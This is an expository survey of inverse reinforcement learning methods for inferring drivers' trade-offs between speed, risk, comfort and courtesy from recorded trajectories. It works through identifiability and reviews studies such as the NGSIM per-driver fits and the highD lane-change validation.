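# Inferring human value trade-offs from driving behaviour, and the limits of identifiability

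## How trade-offs are inferred from driving

Inverse optimal control, which machine-learning researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of statistical methods for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. In driving research, the data are recorded trajectories, typically the position of every car on a stretch of road several times a second. Researchers use these to estimate how much drivers care about speed compared with safety, a smooth ride, or the convenience of the people around them.

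Engineers want such estimates mainly so that automated cars will behave in ways other road users can predict. Economists have fitted closely related models since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and describe one model that recovered Danish car owners' preferences to forecast the effects of a lower car tax. The method is also relevant to the broader hope that a machine could learn human values by watching people. Driving is a reasonable place to test this because recordings are plentiful and a driver's main concerns are few and measurable.

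### A driver behind a slower lorry

Suppose a driver doing 110 km/h comes up behind a lorry doing 85, while another car approaches from behind in the overtaking lane. The driver can brake and stay behind the lorry, pull out at once, or let the other car pass before pulling out.

The state is the situation at one moment. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it by the positions, orientations and speeds of the driver's own car and the cars nearby. An action is what the driver does next with the pedals and the steering wheel. The transition model gives the probability that an action in one state will lead to each possible next state. Here it has to include the chance that the approaching car will brake if the driver pulls out. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions lasting some seconds.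 The driver's policy is the probability of each action in each state, such as a 70% chance of pulling out into a gap of this size.

A feature is a measured property of a trajectory. Huang and colleagues use speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as jolting) and closeness to the cars in front and behind. For closeness to the car in front they take the gap in seconds and compute $e^{-\text{gap}}$, so a two-second gap scores 0.14 and a one-second gap 0.37. Another feature adds up the braking that the driver's manoeuvre forces on others. None of these numbers involves what the driver wants. That comes in with the weights, one number per feature, and the reward function adds up the products:

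$$R(\text{trajectory}) = \theta_1 f_1 + \theta_2 f_2 + \dots = \theta \cdot f$$

A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed.

With only two features, the reward might be $a \times \text{speed} - b \times \text{risk}$. Pulling out now brings some extra speed and some extra risk, and this driver does better by pulling out if $a$ times the extra speed exceeds $b$ times the extra risk, that is, if the extra risk per unit of extra speed is less than $a/b$. A trade-off is therefore a ratio of weights, in this case the most extra risk the driver will accept per unit of extra speed. A driver with weights 4 and 3 ranks every pair of trajectories exactly as a driver with weights 8 and 6 does, which is why Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, count weights as successfully recovered when they are right up to a common scale.

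Stating a trade-off as an exchange rate requires units. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) studied the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and converted all the learned costs to seconds, taking interstate driving at 65 miles per hour as the standard. A left turn or a mile of local road could then be expressed as driving time, and each extra road segment on a route counted as 1.4 seconds. Huang and colleagues instead divide each feature by its largest value in the data, so their weights compare one full range of speed with one full range of jerk. This is convenient for fitting but makes the weights harder to interpret.

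### From behaviour back to reward

Optimal control computes the best policy from a reward function and a transition model. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from behaviour. Rudolf Kalman posed a version of it in 1964 for linear systems with quadratic costs. Ng and Russell (2000) brought it into machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended it for modelling how humans and animals learn, and for giving an artificial agent a reward function that nobody knows how to write by hand.

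They also met the central difficulty straight away, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it always fits but is useless. As a heuristic, they preferred, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

Assuming that drivers always choose what suits them best works poorly in traffic. The same driver facing the same gap will pull out one day and wait the next, and no reward function can make each choice clearly better than the other. Explaining this behaviour requires a model in which drivers usually, but not always, choose what suits them best.

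### The maximum-entropy model

Most driving studies still use a model developed by Ziebart and colleagues. The model's average features, such as speed and closeness to other road users, must match those of the recorded drivers. Many probability distributions over trajectories meet this condition, and some favour particular trajectories even though nothing in the features justifies it. The model therefore follows the principle of maximum entropy and uses the most spread-out distribution that meets the condition.

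The calculation is short. Maximise $-\sum P \log P$ over all distributions $P$, subject to the matching condition and to the probabilities adding up to one. Attach a multiplier $\theta_k$ to the condition on each feature, set the derivative to zero, and $\log P$ comes out as $\theta \cdot f$ plus a constant. Hence

$$P(\text{trajectory}) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\text{all trajectories}} e^{\theta \cdot f}$$

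The multipliers are the weights. The partition function $Z$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. Drivers in this model therefore choose almost at random between options that are about equally good, and more predictably as the difference in reward grows.

A fuller version divides the reward by a number $\sigma$, the choice noise. When $\sigma$ is near zero, the driver almost always takes the best option, and when it is very large, all options are nearly equally likely. Most driving studies set $\sigma$ to one without comment.

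The randomness in drivers' choices can be interpreted in two ways. Economists assume that the driver always picks the best option, but acts partly on things the analyst cannot see, such as being late or having the sun in their eyes. In machine learning, the driver is assumed to choose partly at random. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two interpretations give identical probabilities for every choice when the noise is scaled to match, so no record of states and actions can tell them apart. However, they have considerably different implications for drivers' values. If 27% of drivers stay behind the lorry, the first interpretation implies that they all preferred to stay, while the second allows that some may simply have failed to take the better option.

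The model also assumes that people choose among whole trajectories, which affects the weights. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. Their maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the traffic. An older model, in which the driver compares only the immediate actions, gives the lone route a half and the other two a quarter each. If half of all drivers took the lone route, the older model would fit that with equal rewards, whereas the maximum-entropy model would fit it only if the lone route's reward were $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ units higher than that of either other route.

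### Fitting the weights

The best weights are those that make the recorded trajectories most probable. For recorded trajectories $i = 1, \dots, N$ the log-likelihood is

$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_{i} \left[ \theta \cdot f^{(i)} - \log Z_i(\theta) \right]$$

where $Z_i$ covers every trajectory that starts from the same situation as the $i$-th recorded one. To see how this changes with the weight on, say, speed, differentiate. The first term gives the recorded speed. The derivative of $\log Z_i$ is $\sum f_k e^{\theta \cdot f} / Z_i$, and since $e^{\theta \cdot f}/Z_i$ is just the probability of a trajectory, that sum is the average speed the model expects. So

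$$\frac{\partial \log L}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_{i} \left[ f_k^{(i)} - E_\theta[f_k] \right]$$

or, in words, observed features minus expected features. If the real drivers went faster than the model expects, raise the weight on speed. If they kept further from the car in front, make the weight on closeness more negative. Repeat until the two sets of averages agree. The procedure cannot get stuck on a false summit, because with a reward linear in the weights the loss is convex, as *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The summit can still be a flat ridge, with many sets of weights fitting equally well.

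Once the model's averages match the drivers', the model earns as much reward as they did, whatever their true weights were. Ziebart and colleagues present this as a guarantee, and it is a good one for imitation, but it does not ensure that the fitted weights are the drivers' true weights.

### The sum over all trajectories

The expected features require an average over every trajectory the driver could have taken. With only three pedal positions and three steering positions to choose from every tenth of a second, five seconds of driving has $9^{50}$ possible trajectories, about $5 \times 10^{47}$. The number grows exponentially with the number of steps, and *Driving with Style* (2019), a study of planning for automated cars, gives this growth as the reason the sum over trajectories often cannot be computed. With continuous controls, the sum becomes an integral over many dimensions.

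Ziebart and colleagues could compute the sum over routes without listing them because their road map was a finite network of some 300,000 segments. They could work backwards from the destination, adding up $e^{\theta \cdot f}$ junction by junction, and then forwards to find the expected number of visits to each segment under the model. Driving on a motorway has no such finite map, so researchers have to approximate.

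Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, look only at the neighbourhood of the recorded trajectory. They replace the total reward there by a quadratic, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one with a known answer:

$$\log P \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, g^{\top} H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2} \log |{-H}| - \text{constant}$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the reward at the recorded actions and $H$ its curvature. At a peak $H$ is negative, so the first term is a penalty that vanishes when the slope is zero, and the second term grows as the peak gets sharper. Weights therefore fit well if they place the driver's trajectory at a sharp peak in the reward. A local peak is enough, so someone who takes every bend perfectly on a needlessly long route still provides usable data.

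One study inferred reward functions from people's driving in a simulator, using sixteen 13-second examples of three styles: an aggressive driver who cut other cars off, an evasive one who drove fast but kept clear, and a tailgater. With the learned rewards, the simulated aggressive car averaged 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 for the human in new examples, and spent 12.5 seconds close in front of other cars, against 16.7. The match was worse for the tailgater, at 97.5 km/h against 115.3. The result is impressive for so little data, but it only compares behaviour. Nobody knew the drivers' true reward functions, so the learned ones could not be checked against them.

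Later driving studies often sample possible trajectories instead. Huang and colleagues used naturalistic driving data (recordings of ordinary traffic) from US Highway 101. For each recorded moment, they generated at most 33 smooth five-second trajectories, which stayed in the current lane or moved to a neighbouring one and ended within 5 m/s of the current speed. The sum over these candidates approximates the sum over all possible trajectories. *HAD-Gen* (2025), a more recent system for simulating human-like traffic, uses the same method.

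The drawback is that the inferred weights now depend on which candidate manoeuvres are included. The gradient depends on the difference between what the driver did and the average of the candidates, so an ordinary driver will look cautious if most candidates are reckless, and reckless if most are timid.

### Two choices, two weights

With only two options, the sum has two terms and can be computed exactly. Let $a$ be the weight on speed and $b$ the weight on risk, where risk reduces the reward and both features are measured from 0 to 1. Dividing one option's probability by the other's cancels $Z$, so the log odds equal the difference in reward between the two options.

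Say that pulling out from behind the lorry offers 0.2 more speed and 0.1 more risk than staying put, and that 73% of drivers pull out. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of that is 1. So

$$0.2a - 0.1b = 1$$

One equation is not enough to determine both weights. Weights of 5 and 0 satisfy it, which would mean that drivers do not mind risk at all, but so do weights of 20 and 30, which would mean that they mind it a great deal.

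Now observe a second situation with a tighter gap, where pulling out offers 0.1 more speed and 0.3 more risk, and only 27% go. The log-odds are −1:

$$0.1a - 0.3b = -1$$

The first equation gives $b = 2a - 10$. Substituting this into the second gives $3 - 0.5a = -1$, so $a = 8$ and $b = 6$. With these weights, drivers are evenly split on accepting 0.1 more risk for 0.075 more speed. The weights also imply that 77% of them should accept 0.2 more risk for 0.3 more speed, which someone could check.

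The second situation would not have helped narrow down the weights if it had offered speed and risk in the same proportion as the first. For example, with 0.4 more speed and 0.2 more risk, the equation would be $0.4a - 0.2b = 2$, which is the first one doubled. Every pair of weights that fitted the first situation, from 5 and 0 to 20 and 30, would predict that 88% of drivers pull out, so observing that 88% do would rule out none of those pairs.

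Nearly proportional choices are almost as bad. With a hundred drivers observed in each of the two original situations, the standard error on $b$ is about 1. If the second situation instead offers 0.4 more speed and 0.21 more risk, the standard error rises to about 54, although the true value of $b$ is only 6. Real traffic produces many choices of this kind because driving faster shortens the gap in seconds to the car ahead, so speed and measured risk rise together. Jin and colleagues give a general test for drivers who optimise exactly. They arrange the observations in a matrix whose rank shows whether the weights can be recovered, and further observations help when they raise the rank.

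### Identifiability and bounded rationality

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely, given the model's assumptions. Rawat and Rust phrase the question as whether one can invert the map from a person's preferences and beliefs to their behaviour. Identifiability is separate from precision. Observing a million drivers instead of a hundred makes the estimate of $b$ more precise if they face both situations, but does not help identify $b$ if they all face only the first. Identifiability also depends on the model's assumptions. The example yielded weights of 8 and 6 because it took the features as given and set the choice noise to one. Weights of 16 and 12 with twice the noise would produce the same percentages, so if the noise is unknown, only the ratio of 4 to 3 is identifiable. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even less is identifiable if the form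 of the reward function is unrestricted, even with perfect information about behaviour.

Bounded rationality means acting on limited attention, perception, memory or planning instead of choosing the best action exactly. The maximum-entropy model can accommodate a little of it. Rawat and Rust point to a result in economics that derives the same choice probabilities for a person who must spend effort to learn about the options. But errors in the model go in every direction, and serious ones are rare. A driver who habitually fails to check the mirror, or who always underestimates the speed of approaching cars, errs in one direction, sometimes with serious consequences. Such a driver repeatedly pulls out in front of other cars. The model has no other way to represent this pattern, so the fitting procedure lowers the weight on risk.

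## Individual drivers' weights on highways

Drivers differ in how they trade speed against safety and comfort, and a single set of weights for everyone hides this. Huang and colleagues therefore fitted a separate reward function to each of 100 drivers on US Highway 101, half of whom changed lanes. For comparison, they fitted one reward function for all the drivers.

The recordings come from NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a public collection of vehicle tracks. Cameras filmed vehicles along 640 metres of motorway between 7:50 and 8:05 in the morning. Each vehicle took about 50 to 70 seconds to cover this distance, an average speed of 33 to 46 km/h. The drivers were commuters in dense traffic, so the weights concern small gains in speed close to other vehicles. The weights are weak evidence of how fast the same people would drive on an empty road.

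### One reward function per driver

The study assumes that drivers think up several manoeuvres for the next five seconds, anticipate how each would turn out, and choose among them with the maximum-entropy probabilities. The sampled trajectories, with target speeds 1 m/s apart, represent these manoeuvres. The reward function's eight features are collisions and the features listed in the previous section, with forward and sideways acceleration counted separately.

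Scoring a manoeuvre that the driver did not make requires knowing how the other cars would have responded. The recording cannot show this, so Huang and colleagues simulate it. Cars within 50 metres follow their recorded tracks until the driver's simulated car, or another car that has already had to react, leaves them too small a gap. From then on, they brake according to the intelligent driver model, a standard car-following rule.

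The study found that avoiding risk in front and behind mattered to most drivers, while the weights on speed, comfort and the effect on others varied. One driver, whose weights put speed above comfort, was behind a slower car. Keeping up speed in the same lane would have shortened the gap, and moving left would have made another car brake. The model assigned a probability of nearly 75% to overtaking on the right, which is what the driver did. Another driver's weights put comfort first. The left lane was faster, but moving into it would have taken some acceleration and jerk, and the model assigned a probability of 88% to staying in the same lane.

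### How well the weights predict

Huang and colleagues measure accuracy as the distance between the driver's true final position in a five-second segment and the nearest endpoint among the model's three most probable trajectories. The table gives the average distances.

| Average error after five seconds, in metres | Personal weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Segments used for fitting | 1.57 | 2.23 |
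| Test segments | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| Test segments, other cars never react | 2.15 | 3.17 |
| Test segments, other cars' movements forecast | 2.32 | 2.72 |

On the same test segments, a rule-based model combining the intelligent driver model with a lane-changing rule was off by 4.50 m on average. Assuming that every car keeps its speed gave an error of 4.99 m.

The comparison is unfair to these two simple models because each makes only one guess. For a car that starts at a steady speed, raising a candidate's target speed by 1 m/s moves its endpoint about 2.5 m further on, so three neighbouring candidates span about 5 m of road. The constant-speed model would also do better with an extra guess on either side. It is unknown how much of the advantage would remain if all the models made the same number of guesses.

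The study allows three guesses with both the personal and the shared weights, which makes the difference between them more informative. This difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) and is the study's main evidence that drivers have different reward functions. However, the way the study divided the data weakens this evidence. Huang and colleagues cut each driver's track, which lasts 50 to 70 seconds, into 50 segments of five seconds each. The segments add up to 250 seconds, so they must overlap. If they are evenly spaced over a one-minute drive, each starts about 1.1 seconds after the previous one and shares nearly four seconds with it.

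The study drew 35 of the fifty segments at random for fitting and kept 15 for testing. In such a draw, more than nine in ten test segments have an immediate neighbour among the fitting segments, and practically all overlap with at least one. The personal weights were therefore tested largely on driving that had also been used to fit them. The shared weights were fitted to 150 segments from only 20 vehicles, so they lacked this advantage for most of the 100 drivers. The overlap may account for some of the 0.6 m difference between 2.07 and 2.68.

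Even with the overlap, the error with personal weights rises by almost a third from the fitting segments to the test segments. The paper calls this loss of accuracy marginal, but it is what one would expect from fitting too many weights to too little data. The model fits seven weights to a one-minute drive, which contains about twelve separate five-second stretches.

A better test would be to fit the weights to one of a driver's journeys and use them to predict another. NGSIM can't support this test because it records each vehicle only once, for about a minute. The fitted weights may therefore reflect the driver's lasting preferences or only the circumstances of that minute, such as the lane, the surrounding traffic and how much of a hurry the driver was in. The study assumes they reflect lasting preferences, on the grounds that preferences should not change much in a simple motorway setting.

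The last two rows of the table show how much the results depend on the transition model. When the simulated cars never reacted, both models fitted the training segments slightly better but predicted the test segments worse, especially with shared weights. Huang and colleagues suspect that the sum over candidate trajectories is the cause. If the simulated cars never make room, many lane changes end in crashes that an attentive driver would have prevented in reality. These lane changes then contribute almost nothing to the sum, so the weights are fitted to a narrower set of options than the driver had.

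In the normal set-up, the simulated cars also follow their real future tracks until something disturbs them, so the model assumes that drivers know what everyone else is about to do. When forecasts replace this knowledge, the advantage of personal weights shrinks from 0.6 m to 0.4 m. The authors conclude that personal weights are more sensitive to forecasting errors than shared ones.

### What the weights mean

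Huang and colleagues set the collision weight to −10 instead of learning it from the drivers, because the fixed weight predicted better. Learning it could hardly have worked, because in a recording without a crash the observed collision feature is zero while the expected one is positive. Every fitting step therefore lowers the weight further, and only the penalty on large weights stops it. Data generally can't determine the weight of an event that never occurs in them. A weight of −10 makes the candidate with the worst collision score about 22,000 times less likely than an otherwise equal one without a collision. That is sensible for prediction, but it doesn't show how much speed these drivers would give up to avoid a crash.

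The other weights depend on how the study rescaled the features. Dividing a feature by its largest value $M$ multiplies the weight that fits it by $M$:

$$\theta f = (\theta M)\,\frac{f}{M}$$

Suppose a driver's true weight is −0.5 per unit of jerk and the largest jerk in the data is 4 units. Dividing jerk by that maximum before fitting makes the fitted weight −2. If a single extreme candidate trajectory reaches 8 units, the fitted weight becomes −4, although the driver's preferences are the same. The study marks each driver's three largest weights as the most important features, and this ranking would change with the scaling. Comparing two drivers on the same feature is safer, provided that the feature was scaled by the same maximum for both. But a driver whose weights are all half as large as another's may have the same preferences and choose less consistently, because the model sets everyone's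 choice noise to one.

Real driving is full of small corrections and the candidate trajectories are smooth, so the two hardly ever matched on jerk, one of the comfort features. Huang and colleagues solved this by replacing each recorded trajectory with a smooth curve that has the same start and end. Someone who fidgets with the accelerator therefore gets the same jerk score as someone who holds it steady, as long as both begin and finish the five seconds alike. The weight on jerk can still reflect a preference for gentle manoeuvres, but the smoothing removes much of what passengers feel as a rough ride before the weights are fitted.

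The reward function may not work outside the paper's set of candidates. It only has to rank those candidates, and according to the paper, its use in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent searches freely for the behaviour with the highest reward, "requires further investigation". The candidates either hold their position in the lane or move over by a whole lane, so the fitting doesn't require a penalty for straddling two lanes, and none of the eight features provides one. An agent free to choose any trajectory could therefore drive along the lane marking without being penalised for it.

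### Letting the fitted drivers drive

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested the driving that a fitted reward function produces. They replicated a model that Sadigh and colleagues had built into a controller for automated cars to predict how human drivers will respond. Its reward function has four features: how far the car is from its desired speed, staying near the middle of a lane, staying on the road, and closeness to other cars. Siebinga and colleagues used the highest speed recorded for each vehicle as its desired speed. The model represents closeness to other cars as a bump of fixed size around each of them.

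Siebinga and colleagues used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. From 57 recordings, they extracted all 5,581 cases in which a driver made a single lane change to the left. They left out changes to the right because German law requires drivers to return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model had no feature that could explain obedience to that rule. They treated each lane change as coming from a different driver and fitted a separate set of weights to it.

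The fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes, or 41%. In nearly all of these cases, the procedure was moving towards a positive weight on deviating from the desired speed, which would mean that the driver preferred going slower than their desired speed. This is probably an artefact, because a driver's highest recorded speed is a poor guide to their desired speed while they are stuck behind a lorry, and each vehicle was in view for only about 14 seconds on average.

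Each of the other 3,279 simulated drivers started in the same position and traffic as the human lane change it had been fitted to, and was given the exact future paths of all the other cars. Every human had changed lanes safely. Of the simulated drivers, 40.2% changed lanes, 26.7% crashed into another car, 18.1% stayed in their lane behind the car in front, and 15.0% left the road. With the failed fits included, the model reproduced only 24% of the original lane changes.

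Those that did change lanes left less time to avoid a collision than the humans did. As they crossed the line, the inverse of the time to collision averaged 0.47 per second, compared with 0.19 for the humans. This corresponds to about two seconds before impact if speeds stayed the same, instead of about five.

These results also cast doubt on average distance as a measure of success. Siebinga and colleagues point out that a trajectory that hits a car in the next lane may be only a short distance from the one the human drove. An average error of two or three metres, like those in the NGSIM study, could therefore hide predicted collisions. The NGSIM model's fixed collision weight, the only weight not learned from drivers, presumably prevents such predictions.

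### Features, weights or planner

Such crashes could come from the wrong weights, the wrong features or the wrong planner, which is the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. Siebinga and colleagues attribute them mainly to the features. In many of the individual cases they examined, the human had moved into the bump around a car in the left lane. A person would not consider this dangerous if that car was travelling at a similar speed. The model only measures distance, so it can explain the manoeuvre only by giving closeness a low weight. The simulated driver then has no reason to change lanes, which still lowers its reward, and little reason to brake. It stays behind the slower car and eventually runs into it.

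The drivers kept a safe margin, but they judged it by something like the time to collision. The model does not include that feature, and its low weights, taken at face value, would mean that a large number of German drivers hardly mind crashing. Siebinga and colleagues argue that more data would not have helped, because the weights would still have had to make up for the missing feature. They add that fitting made matters worse, because the learned weights led to crashes, whereas they would have expected hand-chosen weights on the same features to produce badly timed lane changes.

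This argument is convincing about the weights for the cases it covers, but it does not rule out the planner, which planned only 0.2 seconds ahead. In that time, a car driving straight ahead moves about 3 cm to the side at the highest sideways acceleration the study allowed. A lane change takes several seconds, and most of its benefit comes later still, once the lorry is behind. Both problems affect the study's own example, in which a driver squeezes into a slow, crowded left lane to overtake a lorry further on. The move benefits the driver in the long run but cannot do so within the model's horizon. With a horizon of ten seconds, the existing speed feature might have been enough to explain the manoeuvre.

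The fitting and the test also modelled drivers differently. In the fitting, drivers could set their speed in each direction directly, while the simulated drivers in the test could only control their acceleration. The fitting method also allows for human imperfection, whereas the simulated drivers always chose the best action they could find.

Separating the causes would require changing one thing at a time, for example by refitting the same four features with a longer horizon, or by keeping the horizon and replacing distance with time to collision. Siebinga and colleagues recommend time to collision and leave the longer horizon to future work, so their study does not measure how much of the failure each change would fix. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which models 47 people playing a motorway overtaking game, considers horizons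 of 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, 12 to 24 times as long as the one Siebinga and colleagues used.

Features that suit one kind of traffic may also fail in another. According to Siebinga and colleagues, Naumann and colleagues compared cost functions across several driving scenarios in 2020 and found that the suitable functions differed substantially between scenarios. A weight from a motorway study is therefore hard to apply to a junction or a roundabout, where the reward function may need different features.

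### Averaging over different drivers

Despite these problems, there is good reason to estimate separate weights for each driver, because fitting one reward function to a mixed population can give weights that nobody has. The two choices from the previous section show how. In the first, pulling out adds 0.2 to speed and 0.1 to risk; in the second, it adds 0.1 to speed and 0.3 to risk. Suppose all drivers have a weight of 8 on speed, but half have a weight of 6 on risk and half have a weight of 24.

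In the first situation, 73% of the bolder drivers and 31% of the cautious ones pull out, which makes 52% overall. In the second, it is 27% and 0.2%, or about 14% overall. Someone who sees only the overall percentages and assumes a single reward function will solve

$$0.2a - 0.1b = 0.08, \qquad 0.1a - 0.3b = -1.85$$

and find a weight of about 4.2 on speed and 7.6 on risk. Speed now seems to matter half as much as it does to every driver in the population. The weight on risk is also only half the average of 15. The mixture makes people's choices look less consistent than they are, and the model can express this only through smaller weights.

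Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, describes a related problem that arises when the data come from drivers with conflicting styles. The learned reward can become an arbitrary average of those styles, or match one of them for no good reason. Koev's experiments used synthetic drivers, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does in real traffic.

In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked for a compromise between one reward function for everyone and one for each driver by replacing the single cost function with a distribution of cost functions. Their data were 270 trajectories from the public INTERACTION dataset, recorded at two roundabouts, one in Germany and one in the United States. They chose drivers who interacted little with other traffic and used three features: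 squared deviation from a desired speed, squared acceleration and squared jerk.

With one cost function for all drivers, the predicted positions were off by 9.91 m on average. Sorting the trajectories into three clusters and fitting a cost function to each cluster reduced the average error to 8.67 m. The third method fitted a cost function to each trajectory. To predict a new driver's positions, it took the recorded trajectories with the most similar features and averaged their weights, giving the most similar ones the most influence. This reduced the error to 6.46 m.

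Sun and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data generated from cost functions they had chosen, and the single most similar trajectory gave the best predictions. With human drivers, averaging over 19 trajectories worked best, which they attribute to noisy measurements and sparse data. Weights from one real trajectory were apparently too unreliable to use alone, even though the model had only three features and no other cars. The NGSIM study fits seven weights to a minute of driving in heavy traffic, so many of its personal weights are probably similarly uncertain.

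Sun and colleagues also asked ten students with a background in automated driving to watch videos of the simulated drivers and describe their preferences, choosing between keeping to a desired speed, minimising acceleration and no preference. The students' answers largely agreed with the clusters. Because the method had sorted the trajectories by measured speed, acceleration and jerk, this agreement confirms that the clusters look different to an observer, but not that the drivers wanted different things. Someone may drive gently because of an icy road or a sleeping child. The same caution applies to *HAD-Gen*, which first sorts drivers by how closely and how fast they approach the car ahead and then fits one reward function to each group.

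### Larger datasets and newer studies

Newer studies have far more data, but most use it to improve predictions or automated driving. Much of this data also could not show whether a person's weights are stable. For example, *Waymo Open Motion*, one of the largest public collections, contains 104,000 scenes from 570 hours of driving. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) describes its recordings as 20-second segments. This is less time per driver than NGSIM offers.

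*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses about 10,000 of these scenes to learn a single set of weights for city driving. It learns them only from the track of the car that carried the sensors, because that car's driving contained nothing aggressive or unsafe. This is sensible for training an automated car, but it makes the weights a poorer measure of human preferences because it leaves out drivers who accept more risk. The sensor car also belonged to Waymo's self-driving fleet, so to the extent that software was driving it, the weights reflect the choices of Waymo's engineers. The study evaluates its results by how closely the planned trajectories match the recorded ones.

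*TreeIRL* (2025) combines a learned reward function with a search over possible manoeuvres. It was tested on more than 7,000 scenarios, about 40 hours of driving in Las Vegas, from nuPlan, a dataset and simulator for automated driving. The drivers were certainly human, but they were experts operating a test vehicle, and the aim was to compare planners.

A study can also improve its predictions in ways that make the weights harder to interpret. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving*, point out that a model can match drivers' average features and still choose quite different trajectories in a given situation. They therefore chose weights that minimise the expected distance between the model's trajectory and the human's, using 413 manoeuvres from a Beijing ring road. They also added powers of each feature, such as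 the square of jerk, and gave each term its own weight. The extra terms let the model fit the data more flexibly, but no single weight now measures how much a driver dislikes jerk.

Where newer studies do interpret their weights, the numbers should be read cautiously. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025), which models junctions without traffic lights, estimates four weights shared by all drivers. All four started at 1 and stayed close to it. The authors say the four cost terms were already on a similar scale, so equal weights were nearly optimal. That may be right, but the weights would also stay near their starting values if the data hardly constrained them, and they would then be little evidence of how drivers trade off the four terms.

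The same study gives each driver a weight, which it interprets as sensitivity to safety. It finds small weights mainly on fast trajectories and large ones mainly on slow trajectories, so the weight may be little more than another measurement of speed. The plots use only one second of driving, so a person could count as aggressive when approaching a junction and as conservative a few seconds later while waiting to cross.

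Some researchers do not expect drivers' weights to be stable. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) estimates weights for a single instant, to capture the motives behind dangerous behaviour that may come from a momentary lapse of judgement. This is useful for explaining an incident, but it uses the word "weight" loosely, since a driver usually would not endorse a lapse a moment later. *SocialTraj* (2025) infers a single angle for each trajectory, representing the driver's regard for others, to help predict where the car will go.

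The clearest recent evidence on how much the weights contribute to a model's fit comes from smaller vehicles. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fitted a maximum-entropy model to people driving in pairs. Picking among the candidate manoeuvres at random gives an average log-likelihood of −4.77. Giving every feature the same weight raises it to −3.79, and using the fitted weights raises it to −3.35, so equal weights achieve about 70% of the improvement. Most of the model's success comes from having suitable features and candidates, so a good fit is weak evidence that the weights are right.

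The researchers then had to change several of the weights that best explained the human drivers before using them in the final planner. The recorded drivers were nearly always cruising, so the fitted weights did not penalise standing still, whereas the automated vehicle has to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. Ranking manoeuvres at one instant also misses problems that build up over time, such as two vehicles repeatedly swapping sides or one of them spinning on the spot.

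## Concern for other drivers

A driver who changes lanes can force the car behind to brake. Drivers who mind doing this will give up some speed or wait for a larger gap, so a reward function that includes the effect on others should predict their trajectories better than one that leaves it out. Three studies have found that it does. The improvement may not reflect concern for other people, though, because a driver who only wants to avoid being hit from behind would also wait for a larger gap.

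### The courtesy term

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, wanted to stop automated cars from cutting people off. They added a term to the cost function that charges a driver for making someone else worse off:

$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\{0,\; C_{\text{other}} - C_{\text{other}}^{\text{alt}}\}$$

Here $C_{\text{other}}$ is the other driver's cost, $C_{\text{other}}^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost that person could have had in some alternative situation, and $\lambda_c$ is the weight on courtesy. If a driver in the next lane has a cost of 2 when holding their speed and 5 when braking for a tight merge, merging tightly adds $3\lambda_c$ to the merging driver's cost. A driver gets no credit for leaving the other person better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with the psychological finding that people weigh losses more heavily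 than gains.

Courtesy is measured by how much a car inconveniences another driver compared with an alternative. In that alternative, the car can be absent, do everything it can to help, or carry on as before. In a lane change, all three give the same result, since the driver behind would have kept their speed. They give different results when another driver is waiting to turn right and the car approaches from the left. If the alternative is that the car carries on, going first inconveniences nobody. Under the other two, courtesy requires the car to slow down. A weight on courtesy therefore means little unless one knows which alternative was used.

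To test whether people drive this way, Sun and colleagues took 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California from the NGSIM recordings. They fitted two cost functions to 100 of them, one with the courtesy term and one without, then used both to plan trajectories for the other 53. The trajectories planned with the courtesy term were closer to the human ones and left more room for the car behind. The paper shows this gain only in a graph, without a number. Still, the 53 test cases were not used in the fitting, so the gain is not just the better fit that comes from adding any extra weight.

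Adding courtesy also changed the other weights. The weight on speed fell from 20,800 to 196 and the weight on jerk rose from 580 to 67,000, so the ratio between them changed by a factor of about 12,000, even though both cost functions describe the same hundred lane changes. The trade-off these drivers appear to make between speed and comfort therefore depends heavily on whether the model includes courtesy.

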